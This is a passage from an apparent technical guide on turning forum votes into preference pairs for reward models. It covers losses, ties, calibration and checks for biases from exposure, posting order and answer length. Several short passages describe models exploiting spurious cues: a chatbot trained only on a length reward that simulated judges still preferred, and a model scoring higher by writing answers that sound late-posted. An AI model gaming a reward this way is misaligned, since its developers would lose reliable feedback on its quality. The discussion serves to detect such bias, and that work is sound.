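This is a weak reason to put vote ratios into the scaled loss. The annotators had read both replies, whereas a vote ratio also depends on how many people saw each answer. If m is the logarithm of the score ratio, W over Z would count almost seven times as much as Y over X, even though W over Z is one of the pairs that exposure could explain entirely.

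Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also found that preferences derived from separate ratings of each reply worked comparatively poorly for Bradley–Terry training. They suspect that people rate replies on a scale differently from how they choose between two. Forum users also vote on each reply separately, so labels derived from their votes may have the same weakness whichever loss a builder picks.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that margins, scaling factors and soft labels are all ad hoc, because none of them comes from a model of how people state the strength of a preference. A developer might decide that "better" means a probability of 0.85, but nothing in the data supports that number. They propose *ordinal regression*, in which the model learns the cut-off points between the levels along with the quality values:

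P(level k or lower) = σ(cut-off k − (r_A − r_B))

The middle level stands for "about equal". On several benchmarks, this did as well as the older losses or better.

The objection is weaker against vote shares, because the Poisson model gives a basis for the probability. It applies fully to a builder who sorts vote ratios into "small", "medium" and "large" leads and makes up a number for each. Learning the cut-offs wouldn't entirely solve that problem, since a ratio of 2 means something different with six votes than with 600.

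### A separate label for each answer

For their pretraining pairs, Askell and colleagues removed the comparison between the two answers. If A beat B, they made two new pairs, each containing the same answer twice with a different word in front:

- "GOOD" followed by A beats "BAD" followed by A.
- "BAD" followed by B beats "GOOD" followed by B.

Let g be an answer's quality value when marked GOOD minus its value when marked BAD. The loss for the original pair becomes −log σ(g_A) − log σ(−g_B). Each term depends on only one answer, so the model classifies A and B separately instead of comparing them. The value σ(g) estimates the chance that an answer like the one being classified wins its pair.

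If a builder draws one random pair from the running example, W wins whenever it appears, Y two times in three, X one time in three, and Z never. These win rates are the four answers' Borda counts within the question. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose a similar shortcut, which trains an ordinary classifier to separate winners from losers and uses its log-odds as the reward.

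Askell and colleagues pretrained models on the public pairs in each form, then fine-tuned them on small datasets about summaries, sentence endings and ethics. Models pretrained on the converted pairs were about 5 percentage points more accurate after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate after fine-tuning on 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order that may be wrong for the next task and that fine-tuning must first "unscramble", while a rough division into good and bad leaves less to undo.

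The researchers tested this idea with 676 two-letter symbols in a random order. Some models first learned a version of the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Another learned only whether each symbol was in the top or bottom half. All of them then learned the original order. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples a model needed, and with enough scrambling it did worse than a model with no pretraining. The model that had learned the two halves did about as well as one that had learned a moderately scrambled order.

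The result fits the explanation, but the comparison favored the "good" and "bad" labels. The researchers made these labels by dividing the original order into halves, so the labels contained no errors, while the rankings did. If both came from votes, both would contain errors. A fairer test would scramble the order before dividing it into halves.

The conversion makes most sense when a model trains on votes first and on better comparisons later. If the aim is to predict the votes themselves, the conversion discards useful detail about which answer beat which.

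Askell and colleagues added a second loss, which may matter just as much, to train the model to predict the text of the better answer. Without it, a model pretrained on Reddit did better than one with no such pretraining when there were few fine-tuning examples, but fell behind as the number of examples grew. They suspect that the preference loss alone encourages shortcuts, such as judging an answer by its length.

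### Ratings on a fixed scale

Some training methods need a rating for each answer. One reformatted copy of SHP converts the scores to a ten-point scale like this:

- The winner gets 5 + 5 × (score / 78), or 10 if its score is above 78.
- The loser gets the winner's rating minus (score ratio − 1), but never less than 0.

The number 78 is there because about a tenth of the winning answers score higher. The starting value of 5 assumes that any answer with upvotes is decent. Neither number comes from a model of voting, and the results are odd. Here is what happens to X in the running example if every pair goes through the formula:

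| Pair | Rating of the winner | Rating of the loser |
|---|---|---|
| W over X | 10 | 9 |
| Y over X | 10 | 9.5 |
| X over Z | 8.8 | 2.3 |

X has 60 points in every pair, but it gets a higher rating when it loses than when it wins. Z gets 2.3 against X and 0 against W or Y. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore receives contradictory targets for the same text. If a method requires ratings, log(1 + upvotes) at least gives each answer the same rating in every pair, and subtracting the question's average removes some of the effect of traffic.

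### Equal scores

The standard loss has no place for a tie, so most builders drop pairs with equal scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two older models that keep them. With p = exp(r), as before, the chance that A wins is

Rao–Kupper (1967): p_A / (p_A + ν · p_B)

Davidson (1970): p_A / (p_A + p_B + 2ν · √(p_A · p_B))

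The number ν controls how common ties are, and whatever probability the two possible wins leave over belongs to the tie. Rao and Kupper imagined a judge who can't perceive a difference smaller than log ν. Davidson instead wanted the odds between the two possible wins to remain p_A to p_B, as Luce's axiom requires. With ν set so that two equal answers tie half the time, the models give these results:

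| Quality gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |

The effect of dropping ties depends on which model is right. Under Davidson's model, the remaining wins still give the correct gap, though less precisely. Under Rao and Kupper's, dropping ties inflates the estimate of a true gap of 1 to 1.47.

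Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to DPO training for translation and summarisation. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat one member of each tie as the winner, did worse with the added pairs, but the versions based on these two models did not. The tied pairs were ones that an automatic score or an earlier model rated as nearly equal, so the experiment doesn't show how well these versions work with tied votes.

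Vote ties arise differently, because they happen whenever two counts coincide. If two equally good answers share two votes, they tie half the time. With ten votes it's 25%, and with 100 it's 8%. A single ν therefore can't describe a whole forum. (With exactly two votes per pair, Davidson's formula happens to be exact, with ν = 1 and twice the true gap.)

A weighted soft label avoids this problem. A tie at 50 votes each gets a label of 0.5 and a large weight, because it is good evidence that readers liked the answers about equally. A tie at zero gets no weight because nobody voted. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly counts an annotator's tie as half a vote for each reply. Dropping ties while keeping the other soft labels would bring back the bias. If A's true share is 55% and each pair gets two votes, A wins 60% of the pairs that don't tie, which doubles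 the apparent log-odds gap from 0.2 to 0.4.

Readers may prefer one reply to another even when both have the same score. In the Nvidia data, when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time. Forum voters can only vote up or down, so their votes probably fail to capture even more of these preferences.

### When the order is enough

This may not matter if the better answer still gets the higher quality value. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly to choose among them. Any transformation that preserves the order leads to the same choice, and accurate probabilities are harder to achieve than accurate rankings. A correct order is clearly enough for best-of-N sampling.

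But exaggerated gaps can also put replies in the wrong order. Suppose readers on a busy forum prefer worked examples by 55 to 45, with 1,001 votes on each pair. Readers on a quiet forum prefer answers with sources by 70 to 30, with five votes on each pair. The true gaps are 0.2 for worked examples and 0.85 for sources, but hard labels produce gaps of about 7 and 1.6. If the reward model adds up the effects of different features, it will rank a reply with only a worked example above one with only sources, although the votes show a much stronger preference for sources.

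In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the chatbot close to its starting behaviour. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds between two replies by exp(gap / β). Suppose β is 1 and a chatbot includes a worked example half the time. A gap of 0.2 raises that to 55%, which matches the readers' votes, while a gap of 7 raises it to 99.9%. Changing β would fix gaps that were too large by the same factor everywhere, but not gaps that are 35 times too large on one forum and twice too large on another.

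Small gaps have a drawback too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward hardly varies among the replies a chatbot currently writes. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. Soft labels make slow learning more likely because they give weak preferences small gaps. A developer can speed up learning by scaling up all the quality values by the same factor, which keeps the gaps in proportion. This also weakens the penalty unless the developer raises β too.

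For StackExchange, where developers can count upvotes separately, a vote share with a capped weight fits the Poisson model best. On Reddit, hidden downvotes make both the share and the weight less certain, so there is more reason to try hard labels as well. Hard labels are also less risky when developers will use the model only to choose among replies and the questions get similar traffic.

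## Checking a finished dataset against the model's assumptions

Builders of a reward model usually report its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher quality value in pairs it never trained on. In 2023 Stanford released two reward models, both called SteamSHP, trained on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The larger one, with three billion parameters, reached 72.8%, and the smaller one, with 780 million, reached 72.0%. The accuracy of a model trained on SHP alone ranged from 65% to 80% across subreddits.

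These figures show that a model can predict the labels, but they can't reveal a bias in the labels, because the same rule produced the training and test pairs. Suppose the two answers in every pair are equally good, the timestamp filter makes the later one the winner, and a model can identify the later answer from its wording 70% of the time. That model would score 70% without learning anything about quality, and a larger test set would only make the estimate more precise.

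Random errors in the test labels blur the figure further. If a model picks the better answer with probability a, and chance has reversed a share e of the labels, then

measured accuracy = a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e

A measured accuracy of 72% could therefore mean that the model is right 78% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, or that it is right 87% of the time and 20% are wrong. It could even mean that the model is always right and 28% of the labels are wrong.

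The circularity gets worse when a model trained on SHP is used as the judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on four SHP subreddits and evaluates them with the smaller SteamSHP model. If SHP's labels favour answers that sound as if they were posted late, a model could score higher just by writing answers that sound that way.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) got a much less favorable result for SHP in *Human or Synthetic?*, using an outside judge. They trained models from three families on SHP and had another language model compare their replies with reference replies from HH-RLHF. In all three families, training on SHP made the model worse. A gap with better datasets remained even when they required a score ratio above 2, kept one pair per question and used only four subreddits, all at once.

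Banerjee and colleagues suspect the preference labels. But they also trained each model to imitate the winning Reddit comments, and they acknowledge that the judge may not have liked their style. None of their remedies removed the timestamp filter, which is also a possible cause. The checks below help distinguish between such explanations.

### Accuracy against score ratio

Plotting accuracy against score ratio, as Stanford recommends, shows whether clear wins are easier to predict than narrow ones. They should be, because fewer of them are due to luck. A flat line at low accuracy suggests that even large leads come from something the text doesn't contain, such as exposure.

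Accuracy can also be too high. If both answers had equal exposure, and every true vote share was equally likely before anyone voted, a perfect judge of quality would agree with the label this often:

| Upvotes | Score ratio | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 1.25 | 62% |
| 50 and 40 | 1.25 | 85% |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 20 and 10 | 2 | 96% |

A model that gets 75% of the 5-against-4 pairs right must be using something other than quality. The actual accuracy limits are a little lower, since true vote shares probably cluster around one half. They are higher for pairs that passed the timestamp filter, because a winner posted later has usually overcome a head start. The limit depends on the number of votes as well as the ratio, so separate curves for questions with few votes and questions with many are helpful.

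### Length alone

A simple baseline for a reward model is to predict that the longer answer wins. A builder can count how often this rule is right on the test pairs, then measure the reward model's accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did. The rule may be right more than half the time because readers want detail, so that alone isn't a fault. It is a bad sign if the reward model barely beats the rule or does much worse when the shorter answer won.

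Wang and colleagues ran the second test on WorldPM in 2025. Very early in training, the model's accuracy was 82% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and 57% on pairs where it was shorter. A model that used only length would have scored 100% and 0%, so WorldPM had learned something else too, but it relied heavily on length.

An overall figure would have hidden this. If the longer answer won 60% of the pairs, for example, 82% and 57% would average to a respectable 72%, even though the model would choose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, more often than the voters did.

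With more training data, accuracy stayed about level on pairs where the longer answer won, but where the shorter one won, it rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training pairs doubled. Wang and colleagues also used the phi coefficient to measure the correlation between the model's choices and length. When the order of answers is random, this coefficient equals twice the rate at which the model chooses the longer answer, minus 1, so a rate of 66% gives about 0.33. The correlation tended to fall as the data and the models grew, but it stayed above the correlation between length and the voters' labels.

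The change carried over to chatbot replies. When WorldPM models chose the best of 256 replies, models with more training chose shorter replies, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter replies than the 7-billion-parameter model.

More data probably helped because StackExchange has plenty of pairs in which the shorter answer won, which a model can't fit by preferring longer answers. More SHP data would not remove a preference for later answers, because the later answer wins in every SHP pair.

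An older experiment shows how much a smaller model can depend on length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 100,000 StackExchange pairs. It reached 70% accuracy, and its quality values correlated with length at 0.55. They then balanced the data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. The correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy to 61.9%. The first model probably gained some of those eight points by using length as a shortcut, but balancing can also remove real information about how complete an answer is.

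Singhal and colleagues also trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning with a reward based only on how close each reply came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred this chatbot to its starting version 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained with the StackExchange reward model.

### Signs of posting order

A builder can test whether the text of the answers reveals their posting order by training a classifier on unfiltered pairs to predict which answer came later, without showing it any votes. In a dataset made with the timestamp filter, the later answer is always the preferred one, so the classifier's accuracy at predicting posting order is also its accuracy at predicting the label. If it scores 65% and the reward model scores 72%, posting order could explain most of the reward model's advantage over guessing. A score near 50% would mean that this classifier, at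 least, detects few clues to posting order in the text.

A high score doesn't prove that the reward model uses the clue. Adding "as others have said" to some answers and deleting it from others tests this directly. If the model doesn't use the clue, the quality values should hardly change.

This only covers clues that someone has thought of. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, instead use algorithms to propose features that predict preferences, including votes on Stack Overflow answers. They then check each feature for signs that it is spurious. One check, the *channel test*, tests whether a feature captures something outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted. *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.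 Across seven datasets, a few such features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict about preferences. A person can read through a list that short and judge whether readers would care about each feature or whether it only marks a late answer.

### Training on earlier winners and testing on later ones

A stricter test of posting order uses unfiltered pairs. The builder trains one model on pairs in which the earlier answer won and another on an equal number in which the later answer won, then tests both on the same held-out pairs, all won by the later answer. If both models had learned quality, they would score about the same. The first model would do badly, possibly worse than guessing, if it had learned to prefer earlier answers.

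When only one answer in a test pair contains the phrase "as others have said", from the earlier example, the model trained on later winners is right 80% of the time and the model trained on earlier winners is right 20% of the time. If clues like this decide 40% of the test pairs, and both models get 75% of the rest right, their overall accuracies are 77% and 53%.

A small gap is not a concern, because exposure causes more wrong labels among the earlier winners, but a gap of 24 points would be. SHP contains no earlier winners, so this test requires a Reddit archive. The dataset's questions and answers are easy to find there because it includes their identifiers.

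### Quality gaps against vote shares

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher value, not on the size of the difference. To test the size, a builder can group pairs by the predicted probability σ(r_A − r_B) and compare each group's average prediction with A's average vote share. Under the Poisson model with equal exposure, the two averages should match.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, point out that if the winner always comes first, every outcome is a win, and comparing predicted with observed rates makes no sense. They enter each pair twice, once in each order, so that predictions cover the whole range from 0 to 1. They then calculate the *expected calibration error*, the average distance between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group.

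Calibration checks compare predictions with labels, but for vote data they should compare predictions with vote shares, because majority labels exaggerate small leads. Suppose the pairs with predictions near 90% have an average vote share of 60%. The model's quality gap for these pairs is about 2.2 in log-odds, but a 60% vote share corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. Dividing all the quality values by 5.4 would correct this if the model exaggerates every gap by the same factor.

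On Reddit, hidden downvotes make this check approximate.

### Results by number of votes

Separating results by vote count tests whether the exaggeration is the same everywhere. A builder can take pairs in which the winner got between 55% and 65% of the votes and compare questions that drew few votes with questions that drew many. The average quality gap should be similar in both groups. If it grows steadily with the number of votes, the model has learned how busy a question is, and dividing all its values by one number won't correct them.

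The model's accuracy should rise with the number of votes, because chance affects the labels less. If it levels off far below the rate at which people agree with one another, either the model is too weak or the votes depend on something that isn't in the text.

On StackExchange, a builder can also measure how much luck affects the labels without a model, by randomly splitting each pair's votes in half and checking whether both halves have the same winner. If answer A's true share of the votes is 55%, halves of 15 votes each agree 55% of the time, while halves of 500 agree 97% of the time. But two equally good answers would also produce 97% agreement if 22% more people saw one of them. High agreement shows that a label is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out exposure bias, which affects both halves in the same way.

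### Fresh judgments

The most direct check for effects of exposure, herding and acceptance is to ask people to compare the two answers in each pair, shown in random order with the scores, dates and acceptance marks hidden. Low agreement with the labels is a bad result, but it has to be compared with how often people agree with each other. The two annotators in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed on 80% of 50 comparisons of helpfulness and on only 60% of 50 comparisons of summaries.

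Rosset and colleagues collected human judgments on 134 pairs, each containing the top-voted and worst answers to a StackExchange question. People preferred the top-voted answer 79.1% of the time, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. This is encouraging, but these were the easiest pairs to compare, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower. GPT-4 preferred the top-voted answer 94.0% of the time on the same kind of pair. Relying on GPT-4 alone would therefore have greatly overstated how often people agree with the votes.

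About 300 pairs are enough to estimate agreement to within five percentage points. Judging 300 pairs with an earlier winner and 300 with a later one is worth doing before deciding on a timestamp filter. If people agree with 75% of the later wins and 60% of the earlier ones, the filter removes many wrong labels. If the two rates are equal, it discards data without making the labels more accurate.

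The sample should also include the kind of text the reward model will score in use. Rosset and colleagues trained a small model on StackExchange votes alone and tested it on answers written by chatbots. It agreed with people only 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding pairs built by other rules raised this to 66.8%. WorldPM did much better on chatbot replies, so training on votes doesn't always lead to this failure, but testing only on forum answers would not have revealed it.

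### General measures of label noise

Shen and colleagues measure how well a dataset tolerates noise by deliberately reversing some of its labels and retraining. They tested four preference datasets, none built from forum votes, with models of up to seven billion parameters. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

The arithmetic explains why. If readers prefer A with probability q, reversing a share p of the labels changes A's win rate to

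(1 − p) · q + p · (1 − q)

Random reversals turn a 90% preference for A into 66%, which still puts A ahead. The models' predictions moved towards 0.5 in the same way. On one dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the original model had been overconfident. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that the labels are clean. A model that is robust to random reversals also may not be robust to exposure errors, which tend to favour the same kinds of answer repeatedly.

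Other methods look for individual wrong labels. Influence functions estimate how much each training pair improves or worsens a model's results on a small trusted set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied them to HH-RLHF to find labels that favoured responses for their length. Annotators who couldn't see the original labels judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The method is therefore a good way to choose pairs to check by hand, though it finds only labels that conflict with the trusted set.

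Results from using another reward model to detect noise are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues split StackExchange pairs by whether an existing reward model agreed with the label. Models trained on the pairs it agreed with scored about 85% on RewardBench. Those trained on the other pairs scored 20.3% or less, so reversing their choices would have given about 80% or more. The researchers conclude that the labels the reward model disagreed with express real but contrary preferences, not noise.

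If coin tosses had decided every label, the rejected pairs would be exactly those in which the coin contradicted the existing reward model. A model trained on those pairs would learn the opposite of the reward model's preferences, solely because of how the pairs were selected.

The effect of removing the rejected pairs is more informative. Removing them raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for data from Quora, another question-and-answer site, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for StackExchange. StackExchange's labels were evidently already close to the preferences used in this benchmark, though this does not establish that their error rate was low.

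### The recipes compared

Some assumptions can be judged from the recipe without training a model. In the table, "by construction" means that the recipe guarantees the property regardless of readers' preferences. For instance, labels taken from one score per answer can't form a cycle, even if readers' preferences do. "Untestable" means that the published description and fields don't show whether the property holds. The row for Rosset and colleagues covers only their vote-derived pairs.

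SHP and SHP-2 do the most to address exposure, but they do so by fixing the winner of each pair in advance. This is a worse fault than uneven exposure if posting order can be inferred from the text. Anthropic's pairs do less about exposure but don't fix the winner. They are also independent, which any of the other recipes could easily achieve by drawing one random pair per question.

| Recipe | Single scale | Logistic link | No ties | No effect of presentation | Independent comparisons | Selection unrelated to the outcome |
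|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic StackExchange | By construction: one pair per question | Broken: majority labels, varying traffic | By construction: equal scores dropped | Broken: no exposure correction | Satisfied: no answer used twice | Approximated: some close pairs dropped |
| Anthropic Reddit | By construction: one pair per question | Broken: majority labels, varying traffic | By construction: equal scores dropped | Broken: no exposure correction | Satisfied: no answer used twice | Approximated: only ties dropped |
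| SHP | By construction: one score per answer | Broken: majority labels, varying traffic | By construction: equal scores dropped | Approximated: head starts handled, herding not | Broken: answers recur in many pairs | Broken: later answer always wins |
| SHP-2 | By construction: one score per answer | Broken: majority labels, two sites' traffic | By construction: equal scores dropped | Approximated: head starts handled, herding not | Broken: answers recur in many pairs | Broken: later answer always wins |
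| StackExchange Paired | By construction: one score per answer | Broken: majority labels, varying traffic | By construction: one answer always higher | Broken: no exposure correction | Approximated: at most ten pairs per question | Approximated: ties dropped, the rest sampled |
| Rosset and colleagues | By construction: one score per answer | Approximated: margin follows the log vote ratio | By construction: one answer always higher | Broken: no exposure correction | Broken: all pairs used, though grouping limits the harm | Approximated: 30% lead selects questions, not pairs |
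| WorldPM | By construction: one score per answer | Broken: majority labels, varying traffic | By construction: equal scores dropped | Broken: no exposure correction | Untestable: pairs per question not stated | Approximated: only ties dropped |
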